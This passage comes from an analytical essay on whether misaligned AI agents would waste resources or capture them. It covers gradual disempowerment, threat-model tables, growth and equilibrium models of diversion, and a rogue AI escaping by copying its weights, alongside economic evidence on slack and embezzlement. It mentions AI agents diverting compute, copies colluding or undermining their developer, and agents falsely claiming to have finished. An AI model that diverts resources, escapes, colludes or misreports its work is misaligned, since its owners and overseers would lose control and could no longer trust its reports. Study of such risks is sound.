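People might also give up control themselves, one decision at a time, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. This could happen through the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Most people can influence what the economy produces because they earn money by working and then spend it. If AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere by default.

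Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose output rises from 100 to 400 while ordinary people's income rises from 60 to 80. They are a third richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, which is relative disempowerment. Now suppose AI systems also compete for land and energy, and the price of necessities triples. An income of 80 then buys less than half the necessities that 60 did before. People could struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, which is absolute disempowerment.

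This is a hard case for the distinction between waste and capture because every AI agent in it might do exactly what its owner asks. An audit of any single task would then find nothing wrong.

If the lost influence goes to shareholders who decide for themselves how to use it, the result is inequality between people, and the AI systems have captured nothing. If owners keep their legal title but let AI systems make every decision, the systems may control the resources in practice. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine an economy devoted mostly to vast calculations that serve no human purpose, which would be an enormous waste unless the systems could later use what they had built. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires most people to lose control of resources, but no particular agent has to accumulate them.

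Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might not manage to tax AI profits to support everyone else, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy, and states funded by AI profits would have less reason to represent their citizens. Labour's share of US income has stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century despite waves of automation, which is somewhat reassuring. But earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into others. That may not be possible if AI can do nearly all cognitive work.

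Different evidence would count against each of these accounts:

| Threat model | Resource held | Holder | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Money, computing capacity and open options | Any capable agent with long-term goals | Such agents routinely give up resources that would help them |
| Carlsmith | Power over people | Deployed AI systems, taken together | Capable planning systems are in wide use and do not seek power, or people reliably stop those that do |
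| Ely and Szentes | Hardware and the electricity to run it | A lineage of self-copying machines | Buyers or regulators contain even small increases in self-copying |
| Chassang | Productive capacity | The agents that share least with people | Agents keep sharing through many rounds of copying and revision without human control |
| Gradual disempowerment | Income and decision-making roles | Companies, states or AI systems | People keep their influence over institutions that no longer need their work |

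## How do waste and capture grow over time, and do markets restrain them?

Most of these threat models require agents, or lineages of agents, to build up holdings over many years. A small yearly loss can have very different long-term effects depending on whether anyone keeps what people lose.

### A two-line growth model

Suppose that human wealth *H* would grow at 5 per cent a year, but AI agents divert 1 per cent of it each year. If the agents keep what they divert and invest it at a return of *r*, their wealth *A* grows too:

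yearly change in *H* = 0.05*H* − 0.01*H*

yearly change in *A* = *rA* + 0.01*H*

If the agents destroy the 1 per cent instead, *A* stays at zero and the first line doesn't change. Either way, human wealth grows at 4 per cent. Starting from 100, it reaches 332 after 30 years, instead of 448 without diversion. People can see from their own accounts that 116 is missing, but they can't tell whether the agents kept it or destroyed it.

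The model assumes that growth is continuous, that the agents start with nothing and spend nothing, that nobody detects the diversion or takes anything back, and that the agents' investments don't affect the growth of human wealth. After *t* years, the agents' wealth relative to people's is then

*A*/*H* = 0.01 × (exp((*r* − 0.04)*t*) − 1)/(*r* − 0.04).

| What happens to the 1 per cent | Agents' wealth after 30 years | When agents match people |
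|---|---|---|
| Agents destroy it | 0 | Never |
| Agents keep it and earn 2.5% | 80 | Never |
| Agents keep it and earn 5% | 116 | After about 69 years |
| Agents keep it and earn 10% | 279 | After about 32 years |

If the agents earn a 5 per cent return, they hold exactly as much as people have lost, including lost growth, because the money would have grown equally fast in people's hands. At 10 per cent, they hold far more than people have lost. At 2.5 per cent, their existing holdings grow more slowly than human wealth, so their share of all wealth rises and levels off at 40 per cent.

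The result depends mainly on the return the agents earn. If they earn 10 per cent, cutting the diversion to a tenth of its size, 0.1 per cent a year, means they still draw level with people, but after about 77 years instead of about 32. Cutting the return from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent prevents them from ever drawing level. At a return of 5 per cent or more, they eventually do so with any steady diversion, however small.

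Detection and spending also reduce the agents' net return. Agents that earn 10 per cent a year but lose 7.5 per cent of their holdings to spending and confiscation are in the same position as agents that earn 2.5 per cent and lose nothing, leaving aside whatever people recover.

The faster scenarios depend on demanding assumptions. To divert one per cent of all human wealth, which is a fifth of its yearly growth, agents would need access to much of the economy. They would also have to keep earning 10 per cent as their share rose to half of all wealth, which is hard to imagine unless the whole economy were growing much faster.

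### How prices discourage diversion

The growth model fixes the rate of diversion, but agents might divert less if useful work paid better. Pinter studies this in a general equilibrium model, one that works out wages, output and diversion together. As in the earlier example with 1,000 GPU-hours, each agent values both its firm's profit and a proxy score from an unauthorised task. It goes on diverting capacity until

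share of profit the firm expects to keep × profit from one more useful unit = score from one more diverted unit.

Agents first divide their capacity between useful work and diversion, and firms then hire workers to work with the useful part. If all agents divert more, firms want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms employ them all. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline.

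In Pinter's main illustration, if every agent diverts half its capacity, output and wages fall by 13 per cent, and one more unit of useful capacity earns 74 per cent more than it would with no diversion. But it would earn 59 per cent more even at the old wage, because the first units of useful work are worth the most to a firm. The market's effect, through lower wages, is only the remaining 15 percentage points.

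For prices to restrain an agent, the agent must also care about profit. An agent that valued only its score would ignore wages. *An Economy of AI Agents* says prices might also mislead if agents are systematically biased towards certain marketplaces or if third parties manipulate agents' choices.

### Why there can be two stable outcomes

Diversion at one firm can hurt others, for example when an agent disrupts software that many firms share. Pinter assumes that a common loss, in which every firm and worker loses the same fraction of income, becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total. Such a loss reduces profit but not the proxy score. A coding agent can get credit for passing a test today even if its firm loses the income from the software tomorrow. Agents that expect a common loss therefore divert more, because useful work becomes less attractive relative to raising the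 score.

This can make expectations self-fulfilling. In Pinter's main illustration, a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output. If agents expect total diversion of 3 per cent, the chance of a loss is about 14 per cent, and each agent does best by diverting 3 per cent. If they expect 87 per cent, a loss is almost certain, and each does best by diverting 87 per cent. Output is then about a third lower even before the loss. The agents have the same goals and abilities in both cases. A third equilibrium, at 35 per cent, is unstable because agents that expected slightly more diversion would divert more still.

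A modest change in the agents' goals can remove one of the stable outcomes. If they put about 18 per cent more weight on the score, only the high-diversion outcome remains. With about 27 per cent less weight on it, they divert nothing, even though their goals are still misaligned. The model does not describe how an economy would move from one outcome to the other.

The feedback depends on the score being safer than profit. Pinter shows that the feedback disappears if a common loss reduces the score and profit by the same proportion, although diversion still makes the loss more likely.

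### How much AI capacity and checking firms buy

Pinter also lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Owners foresee how their own agents will behave but take wages and the shared risk as given. In a one-sector economy, they therefore install too much whenever agents divert some capacity and the risk feedback is not too strong. When all firms expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. The added diversion makes a common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. In one example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity, but human welfare would be highest at about 0.86 units.

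With two sectors, the market may install too little AI capacity in one of them. Suppose that one sector makes software, the other makes consumer devices, and a final product needs both. Extra AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and software agents return some of their capacity to useful work. In Pinter's example, software agents divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 per cent, so a small expansion in devices reduces total diversion and raises welfare. A small tax on AI capacity therefore does harm if it applies only to devices, but helps if it applies to software or to both sectors.

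This reversal is fairly robust to changes in the agents' goals. Pinter tried 27 weightings of the proxy scores, and expanding the device sector raised welfare under 25 of them, though it reduced total diversion under only 14. But the reversal disappears if the two goods are close enough substitutes, because a shortage of software then barely raises its price.

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn. More verification reduces diversion, but firms don't necessarily buy too little of it. When all of them verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which cancels part of the benefit each owner expected. Owners would spend slightly too much on verification if they shared no risk. When they do share risk, verification also protects other firms, so owners could spend either too much or too little. However, Pinter finds that moving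 a little money from capacity to verification, starting from what firms would choose for themselves, raises welfare because it maintains useful output while reducing diversion and the chance of a common loss.

These results show the direction of each effect, but the size depends on quantities nobody has measured. To get plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) three times each to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of a common loss. All twelve responses imply that there is a single equilibrium and that shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

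The low diversion is mostly an input to the exercise, because Pinter asked the models how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. The models also disagreed about what counts as diversion. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply about a 68 and an 83 per cent chance of a common loss. The exercise makes its assumptions explicit, but AI models' guesses are weak evidence of how much AI agents actually divert.

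### What if agents could keep what they divert?

No version of Pinter's model lets them, so all the misalignment in it is wasteful.

This kind of waste can limit itself. In Pinter's example with many periods, a common loss destroys 20 per cent of income. Households save less, so AI capacity in the next period is 20 per cent lower. This makes useful capacity scarcer and more valuable, so agents divert 7.5 per cent of it instead of 10 per cent, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent. Diversion rises again only as households rebuild AI capacity. In the growth model, by contrast, whatever agents keep in one year earns a return in the next.

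Prices may also restrain capture less. Suppose an agent sells its firm's computing hours to another firm that uses them for the same kind of work. Total output doesn't fall, so wages don't fall, and the agent gets no new reason to stop. If computing capacity became scarce for some other reason, honest work would pay better, but so would selling stolen hours. An agent that valued a dollar in its own account more than a dollar of its firm's profit would sell the hours whether or not capacity was scarce.

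Prices would again restrain the agent if it used the hours itself, for example to train its own model, because production would then lose them. But Pinter's agents also stop because each extra unit of score takes more capacity to earn, and an agent with a long-term use for computing capacity might not face diminishing returns so soon. On the other hand, its savings, unlike a test score, could be lost in a common disaster, which would weaken the feedback from shared risk. The existing model does not show the net effect, so its reassuring results should not be extended to agents that save.

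### Does competition among agents help?

People might also restrain agents by switching to ones that keep less for themselves. The hidden-effort example showed that underbidding can't remove every rent, but a customer who can compare several agents may still get better service from each.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that competing AI providers, each with its own goals, can serve a user about as well as a single, perfectly aligned model would. This can happen if some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to the user's own. For example, suppose the user wants *u*, one provider wants *u* + *b* and another wants *u* − *b*, where *b* is a bias towards a certain brand. The average of the two providers' goals is *u*, so the biases cancel.

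The condition fails if all the agents are biased in the same direction. For example, no weighted average of *u* + *b* and *u* + 2*b* equals *u*. If *b* is a preference for one brand, a rival may well have the opposite preference, but all the agents may share a desire to keep some of the customer's resources, particularly if developers trained them in similar ways. This kind of competition therefore seems better at correcting errors specific to individual agents than at limiting a shared tendency to accumulate resources.

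*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different goals. When providers can't tailor their models to individual users, the guarantee requires a stronger condition. In both papers, providers compete over how well their models serve users, and neither result concerns what an agent does with savings.

Competition is also weaker if one controller directs the agents at many firms. Diversion lowers the wages the controller's clients pay, and the controller takes this into account, so it has more reason to divert. If the risk of a common loss is held fixed and labour's share of output is 40 per cent, Pinter's formula implies that putting every firm under one controller has the same effect as raising the weight on the proxy score by two thirds. But a large controller also bears more of the risk it creates, so concentration can reduce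 diversion when that risk is sensitive enough to what agents do. This matters for copies of one model because they might act as a single controller even if nobody planned it.

Even effective competition may only delay the growth of capture. It reduces the share that agents divert, but the growth model is less sensitive to that share than to the return on what they keep.

### How far behind would an escaped AI start?

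An AI system that escaped from its developer would not be guaranteed a steady share of human wealth. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, consider a story in which a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to build an AI called Alice, which copies itself onto the internet. Alpha has to spend resources keeping its own copy aligned (the "alignment tax") and Alice does not, so Alice grows faster and takes over the world. The obvious weakness of this story is that Alpha starts with between 100 and 1,000,000 times as many resources as Alice.

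If Alpha's wealth grows at 5 per cent a year and Alice's at 10, both compounded continuously, Alice takes about 92 years to close a hundredfold gap and about 276 to close a millionfold one. Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth as much. They say the employee would need 13 years to catch up at twice the fund's growth rate, but that is right only if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year. A commenter, Hoagy, calculated 189 years for a fund growing at 5 per cent and an employee at 10, but the correct figure with yearly compounding is 198.

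Xu and Shulman think comparing bank balances is misleading. An employee who knows the fund's trading strategies may leave with knowledge worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund's value than 0.01 per cent, and can sell it to a rival. Alice can likewise copy its own weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model can do. Copying removes nothing from Alpha's computers, so Alpha would see no shortfall until a competitor appeared.

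To estimate what the weights would be worth to a rival called Beta, they assume that a monopoly on the technology is worth one to three times the $1 trillion training cost, that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits, and that Beta wins 10 to 50 per cent of the market. They conclude that Beta would value the weights at $50 billion to $1.5 trillion, although these assumptions put the top of the range at $750 billion. If investors also foresee that AI will produce most of the world's output, the market for such models will be a sizeable part of the world economy, and so will Alice's share of its value.

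The estimate depends on how the two companies compete. Ben Pace, another commenter, pointed out that two sellers can undercut each other until prices approach the cost of production, which would cut profits by much more than half. Xu agreed that this cost is very low for software and had not found data on what happens in practice. Xu and Shulman also acknowledge that customers may distrust a rogue AI and that courts may act against a company using stolen technology. Alice might therefore get much less for its weights. But if Alpha's wealth is also about $1 trillion, even $50 billion would reduce Alpha's lead from the top of Xu and Shulman's range to a factor of about 20.

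Other commenters objected to measuring the contest in resources at all. Donald Hobson argued that the comparison assumes wealth grows only through slow reinvestment, when an AI could steal money or manipulate the people who control it. The growth model makes the same simplification. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo added that the copy of Alice still working for Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company, and that Alpha might be unable to fix this however much it spent. Alpha would also have advantages, including the chance to ask the government to use force.

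Kokotajlo's point about the remaining copy weakens the argument from starting resources most. That argument assumes Alpha controls everything Alice leaves behind. In Christiano's recent scenario Alpha does not, because the agents start with their developer's computers as well as their own weights.

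## How much of what organisations lose is slack, and how much is embezzlement?

Nobody has measured how much widely used AI agents divert or how much of that they keep, but economists have studied similar losses in human organisations. An organisation can lose resources to slack, when it uses more than its output requires, or to embezzlement, when someone entrusted with the resources steals them. Both may appear in its accounts as the same excess cost, so researchers have had to distinguish them indirectly.

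### Why Italian public bodies overpaid for desks and paper

Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, asked why some Italian public bodies pay more than others for the same goods. They call overspending active waste if it benefits the decision-maker, for example through a bribe. They call it passive waste if the decision-maker gains nothing, as when red tape pushes up the price, or when officials don't know how to find a good price or have no incentive to look for one.

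The data come from a survey that Italy's statistical agency ran with the Treasury. Lotti, Muço and colleagues later reanalysed it in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (2023). They count 6,068 purchases of 21 types of goods by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005. The buyers included ministries, town councils, health centres and universities, and the goods ranged from paper and office chairs to laptops and phone contracts. More than 70 per cent of the bodies surveyed responded, and they could answer from purchase records rather than memory.

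Standardised goods make the comparison fair. A more expensive hospital building may be a better building, but a ream of paper is much the same everywhere. For more complicated products such as laptops, the survey recorded details like processor and screen size, so the economists could compare similar machines.

*Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Prat, Valletti and Bandiera, 2008), an earlier version of the study, reports that the central administration paid at least 22 per cent more than semi-autonomous agencies such as universities, with local government in between. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Buyer Competence and Procurement Renegotiations*, the public bodies would have saved 21 per cent of their spending if they had all paid as little as the buyers at the tenth percentile, who paid less than about nine tenths of the others. If the same were true of all public purchases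 of goods and services, the savings could reach 1.6 to 2.1 per cent of Italy's GDP a year.

These gaps don't show whether anyone took a bribe, so the economists looked at what happened when officials got the chance to stop overpaying.

### What officials did when they could pay less

In 2000 Italy set up a national purchasing agency called Consip. It negotiates agreements that commit a supplier to deliver goods at a fixed price to any public body that asks for them. While an agreement was in force, officials could buy under it or keep using their own suppliers.

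Suppose a capable buyer can get a desk for €100 and the agency's price is €105. Each official values a euro saved for the office's budget at 20 cents.

| Office | Price it pays now | Bribe to the official | What switching is worth to the official | Does it switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: official can't find a good price | €130 | 0 | 25 × 0.2 = €5 | Yes |
| B: official takes a bribe | €130 | €15 | 5 − 15 = −€10 | No |
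| C: official buys well | €100 | 0 | −5 × 0.2 = −€1 | No |

Offices A and B pay the same price, so an auditor who saw only their invoices could not tell them apart. But A's official is glad to use the agency, while B's official would lose the bribe, because a fixed price leaves no room for one. The offices with the highest prices will therefore be the most likely to switch if most of the offices that overpay are like A, and the least likely if most are like B.

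Economists call this a revealed-preference argument because it infers what people want from what they choose, so nobody has to catch a corrupt official or get one to confess. In the Italian data, the bodies that paid the most were more likely to buy from the agency, which suggests that most of them had been overpaying without benefiting from it. Bandiera and colleagues then modelled the officials' choices and estimated that 83 per cent of the waste was passive. Since the bodies could have saved 21 per cent of their spending, passive waste came to about 17 per cent of spending and active waste to a little under 4 per cent.

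Passive waste is not the same as deadweight loss. When office A overpays by €30, some of the money may cover the supplier's real costs, such as paperwork, but the rest is extra profit. Active waste is not exactly capture either. Only half of office B's €30 reaches the official, who might have taken it as an expensive dinner instead of cash.

### How reliable is the 83 per cent?

A rule required the central administration to use the agency from 2000 to 2002 and covered all public bodies for part of 2003, before becoming optional. Officials could avoid it by declaring that the agency's goods did not meet their needs. But the central administration, which paid the highest prices, was under the rule for longest, and Lotti and colleagues note that this longer period may help explain why it bought more from the agency. The rule could therefore explain some of the link between high prices and switching,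 so comparisons between bodies under the same rule are more informative.

The test can also misclassify individual officials. A corrupt official might switch to the agency for fear of being caught, since anyone can compare its prices with the office's, and the test would then count the earlier bribes as passive waste. An honest official might stay with an expensive local supplier because it gives better service, and the test would count that as corruption.

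Another difficulty is that the agency changed the economists' benchmark prices. Lotti and colleagues found that after the agency entered a market, bodies that still bought for themselves paid 22 per cent less than before. Bandiera and colleagues had estimated that buying through the agency saved 28 per cent compared with buying independently. Allowing for the fall in independent prices raises that figure to 37 per cent, and accounting for brands lowers it to 20 per cent.

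The same reanalysis partly supports the original conclusion. Prices fell most for the less competent buyers and for complicated goods such as laptops and projectors, and the fall outlasted the agency's agreements. Compared with before the agency's entry, prices were about 23 per cent lower while an agreement was in force and about 43 per cent lower when none was. If officials had only been using the agency as a bargaining threat, prices should have risen once the threat lapsed. Lotti and colleagues conclude that officials had learned what things ought to cost. They add that a public benchmark may discourage corruption by making inflated prices look suspicious, so part of the fall could have come from smaller bribes.

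The study's omissions are probably more serious. It measures waste by comparing Italian public bodies with each other, so it misses any bribe that even the cheapest buyers were paying. It also measures only the price of each item, so an official who ordered 200 chairs at a good price and sold 50 of them would look like an excellent buyer. And it covers goods such as desks and paper, which offer fewer chances to steal than construction does. The economist Benjamin Olken measured theft from village road projects in Indonesia by having engineers dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate what the roads had really cost.

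### Competence and corruption elsewhere

Fritz, Incoronato and van der List (2025), in *Declining Free Lunch*, apply the same distinction to money that Italian municipalities failed to spend. The European Union's regional development programme gives them funds outside their ordinary budgets, and they lose whatever they do not use by the end of each funding period. Even so, 20 per cent of the money committed to approved projects was never paid out. Projects that never started accounted for 5.2 per cent of commitments and unfinished ones for 13.5 per cent. The rest was savings on completed projects.

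Municipalities with more staff per inhabitant left less money unspent, while those with more recorded corruption cases did not leave more unspent. This again points to passive waste, though a fairly large difference in staffing (one standard deviation) goes with a fall of only about 1 percentage point in the unspent share. Municipalities with more recorded corruption cases did commit more money to projects that started and then stalled, perhaps because officials can profit from the first contracts and have little reason to finish the work. These are correlations, and recorded corruption cases include only officials who came under investigation.

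FREE Policy Briefs describes similar research in other countries. In Russia, differences between purchasing officials and organisations explain more than 40 per cent of the variation in prices for the same product. That figure doesn't separate incompetence from bribery, since both would lead an official to pay higher prices. A study of US federal offices gets closer to isolating the effect of competence by using the unexpected deaths of key employees, which disrupt some offices more than others. It finds that raising an office's competence by one standard deviation reduces delays by 23 per cent and cost overruns by 29 per cent.

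### What managers do with slack

Private companies also use more than they need. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963) gives the standard account of this organisational slack. It describes a company as a coalition of workers, managers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom needs a certain minimum to stay. Slack is whatever the company pays out beyond those minimums, such as higher wages than it needs to keep its staff, or departments that grow without anyone checking what they add. Slack builds up in good years, and the company can cut it in bad ones. Much of it is rent, because somebody receives it.

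The economist Harvey Leibenstein was more interested in output that nobody receives. In 1966 he compared Harberger's tiny estimate of the deadweight loss from monopoly with reports of factories that had raised their output substantially by making simple changes to how they organised work. In one example, two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for years workers at one produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other. Then the worse refinery got new managers and began to improve quickly with the same workforce. Leibenstein called the shortfall X-inefficiency and blamed it on weak motivation and on employment contracts that can't specify everything a worker should do.

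George Stigler objected in 1976 that people who produce less than they could are usually getting something else they want, such as leisure. If so, some of the waste Leibenstein described is a benefit that people consume, though either way nobody ends up with a resource to use later.

Michael Jensen, who had developed the theory of agency costs with Meckling, described managers who do end up with more resources. In a 1986 article, he defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth funding. Shareholders would like to receive it, but managers often prefer to spend it on growth, because a bigger company gives them more resources to control. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which became rich in cash when prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies kept exploring even though the average return was less than the cost of capital, and also bought businesses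 they knew little about. Mobil, for example, bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores.

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether managers build empires or take it easy when nobody is watching. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which gave managers less reason to fear losing their jobs to a new owner. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so the economists could compare factories in the same place whose parent companies came under different laws.

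Managers with the new protection closed fewer old factories, but they also opened fewer new ones, whereas empire builders would have opened more. They paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff, and productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers would rather avoid hard decisions and arguments with their workers than run a larger company. In that case, most of what shareholders lost went to staff or was wasted, and the managers gained little beyond an easier job.

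Later researchers have questioned whether the laws made much difference. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in 2016 that companies could already block hostile bids with a "poison pill", which makes a takeover ruinously expensive for the bidder. In 2018 Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry found that the results of studies like this one can change when researchers account for other takeover laws, court rulings and companies that lobbied for protection. The quiet-life result is evidence that not all managers want to build empires, but it doesn't show how many do.

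### How investigators estimate fraud

The most widely quoted figure for theft by staff comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) reports its members' estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year. This estimate is a professional opinion. The report also analyses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, but these can't confirm the figure because they cover only organisations where someone found a fraud.

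Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the cases are not typical frauds either. They also cover more than embezzlement. In 90 per cent of them an employee stole or misused the employer's assets, but 45 per cent involved corruption and 6 per cent false accounts (some cases fell into more than one category). For false accounts, ACFE counts the whole misstatement as the loss, although nobody may have taken that amount.

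ACFE also applies the 5 per cent to gross world product, which gives more than $5.5 trillion a year. That figure is best read as an illustration, because the 5 per cent is a share of revenue, and adding up revenues counts some things twice. For example, the price of flour is part of both the miller's revenue and the baker's, but gross world product includes it only once.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimates that fraud cost the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, based on data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. That is about 3 to 7 per cent of what the government committed to spend. The office, which audits federal spending for Congress, collected figures from 12 agencies responsible for about 90 per cent of that money. It sorted them into fraud confirmed by a court or other formal process, detected potential fraud, and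 undetected potential fraud.

No data exist on undetected fraud, so GAO inferred it from what agencies had detected. It tried several assumptions about how the two are related and ran a simulation that drew values at random from plausible ranges. The published range covers the middle 90 per cent of the results. The White House budget office disagreed with the estimate. GAO defends it partly by saying it is in line with other estimates, but one of these is ACFE's 5 per cent, which adds little independent support.

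Most of the fraud GAO counts is also different from embezzlement. Its definition covers obtaining something of value from the government through wilful misrepresentation, so it includes outsiders who lie on a benefit claim or loan application. For instance, GAO earlier estimated that fraudulent unemployment payments during the pandemic totalled $100 billion to $135 billion.

US agencies reported about $247 billion of improper payments for fiscal year 2022 and $236 billion for 2023. They estimated these totals by checking the documents behind a random sample of payments in programmes at particular risk. The totals include honest mistakes, underpayments, and payments that may have been correct but lacked the right paperwork. Reviewers check that documents are there but may not notice forgeries. All fraudulent payments are improper by definition, yet the top of GAO's range for fraud is higher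 than the total for improper payments, because the two estimates cover different programmes and use different methods.

| What was lost | Estimate | Who gained | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending by Italian public bodies | 21% of spending, of which 83% passive | Suppliers, and some officials | Comparing prices and observing who switched |
| EU funds that Italian municipalities left unspent | 20% of commitments | Mostly nobody | Payment records |
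| Fraud by staff worldwide | 5% of revenue | Staff and accomplices | Fraud examiners' opinion |
| Fraud against the US government | 3–7% of spending commitments | Often outsiders | Simulation from known cases |
| Improper US payments | $236 billion in 2023 | Anyone paid too much | Checking a sample of documents |

These figures describe different organisations and different kinds of loss, so dividing one by another would not give a meaningful ratio of slack to theft. The Italian purchasing study is the only one here that estimates both kinds of waste from the same purchases, and it puts passive waste at nearly five times active waste.

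### Why embezzlement is undercounted

Embezzlers have to hide what they do, while people in an inefficient office have no particular reason to hide how they work. The typical fraud in ACFE's cases had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Employers who discover a theft may also prefer to keep quiet. In 46 per cent of the cases, the victim did not go to law enforcement. About half of those victims thought internal discipline was punishment enough, and 35 per cent feared bad publicity. Police and court records therefore miss many thefts that employers know about, in addition to all undetected thefts.

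Some undetected theft also ends up in the figures for slack. Economists usually measure slack as the unexplained gap in output between similar organisations. If someone had been stealing fuel from the less productive Egyptian refinery, Leibenstein's comparison would have recorded the missing fuel as inefficiency. The Italian study reduces this problem by looking at choices as well as prices, but most productivity research has no such check.

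Not all of the errors bias the estimates in the same direction. Fraud examiners spend their careers looking at fraud, so they may overestimate how common it is, and their largest cases make an ordinary theft look bigger than it is.

### When a small average hides a ruinous loss

Suppose each of 1,000 companies loses $200,000 a year to slack, and one of them also loses $20 million to a thief. Theft costs an average of $20,000 per company, a tenth as much as slack. Nearly every company would be right to worry more about slack, but the one with the thief may go bankrupt. The thief also has $20 million to spend, while nobody gained anything close to that from the $200 million lost to slack.

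Losses from real frauds are just as uneven. The median loss in ACFE's cases is $104,000 and the mean is $1,457,000, fourteen times as much. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, and three quarters cost $600,000 or less. Even if every case in the cheapest three quarters had cost the maximum for its quarter ($22,000, $104,000 or $600,000), together they would have contributed only about $182,000 to the mean. The most expensive quarter must therefore account for at least 87 per cent of the money lost. The true figure is probably higher, because ACFE scaled down the largest losses before calculating the mean.

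The median loss was $475,000 when the culprit was an owner or executive and $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee. But a junior employee with enough access can also steal a large sum. Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a town of about 16,000 people, stole more than $53 million from it between 1990 and 2012. The theft came to light when another official asked for the bank statements while Crundwell was away. Until then, a count of known thefts would have included none of the town's losses.

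### Do AI agents resemble human staff?

The evidence on motives transfers worst to AI agents. Managers may like a quiet life because effort and conflict are unpleasant, but an AI agent does not tire, and the computing it uses costs its principal money without making the agent uncomfortable. People also steal for reasons that an agent may not have. The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for a 1953 book and concluded that they had typically faced a money problem they felt unable to share with anyone. An agent has no gambling debts to hide, but it also has no salary or pension to lose if someone catches it.

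Bertrand and Mullainathan's result offers little reassurance about AI, because it concerns human tastes. It suggests that many people with unsupervised power prefer comfort to growth. An agent with long-term goals and no taste for comfort might behave more like Jensen's managers, who hold on to resources because they want to control them.

Waste that comes from ignorance or bad procedures doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so the evidence on it should carry over better to AI agents. An agent that can't see what resources its actions use is much like an official who doesn't know the price of a desk. Agents can also show something like laziness without fatigue, as when the models Greenblatt worked with stopped early and claimed to have finished.

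More capable agents should waste less in this way, which would change the balance between waste and capture. In the Italian figures, passive waste is about 17.4 per cent of spending and active waste is 3.6 per cent. If a buyer who knew every supplier's prices cut passive waste to 4 per cent and active waste stayed the same, the total loss would fall by nearly two thirds. But the active share of that loss would rise from 17 to 47 per cent, though nobody had become more dishonest. A ratio measured on today's agents could therefore go out of date quickly, though the outside-option test might still work on their successors.

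AI agents may also use what they steal differently from people. A human thief can spend the proceeds on houses or holidays, but an agent has no such expenses, so it might save or invest nearly everything it took. If so, AI agents would accumulate more wealth than people from the same amount of theft.

Copying an AI model matters most for rare, ruinous cases. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being a thief. The employer will have one thief on average, has about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one, and will almost certainly never have hundreds. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one AI model replace them, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is disposed to steal. The expected number of thieves is still one, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that no copy steals and a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them do.

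Organisations already lose more per case when people steal in groups. In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together. Human conspirators have to find and trust each other first, but copies of an AI with the same goals might not need to.

Copies also make a clean record less informative. A year of honest work by 1,000 employees is evidence about 1,000 separate people, but the same record from 1,000 copies is evidence about only one model, in the situations it has met so far. If that model would steal only in a situation that hasn't come up yet, every copy in that situation could start stealing at the same time.

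## Do the same remedies work against slack and embezzlement?

An organisation that spends too much can watch its staff more closely or help them do a better job. Closer inspection makes sense if someone is stealing, but it may only add paperwork if officials overpay because they lack skill or have to follow cumbersome rules. The Italian purchasing study classed 83 per cent of waste as this second kind, which it calls passive. Economists have tested both remedies on public spending, and several also measured how a remedy for one kind of loss affected the other.

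### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

The clearest test of audits is the road experiment mentioned earlier. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800. A village normally had a 4 per cent chance of an audit, but in 283 villages officials learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly come.

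Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each, 40 centimetres square, to measure how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken could then estimate what each road had cost and compare that with what the village reported spending. Some sand blows off the truck even when nobody steals any, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost.

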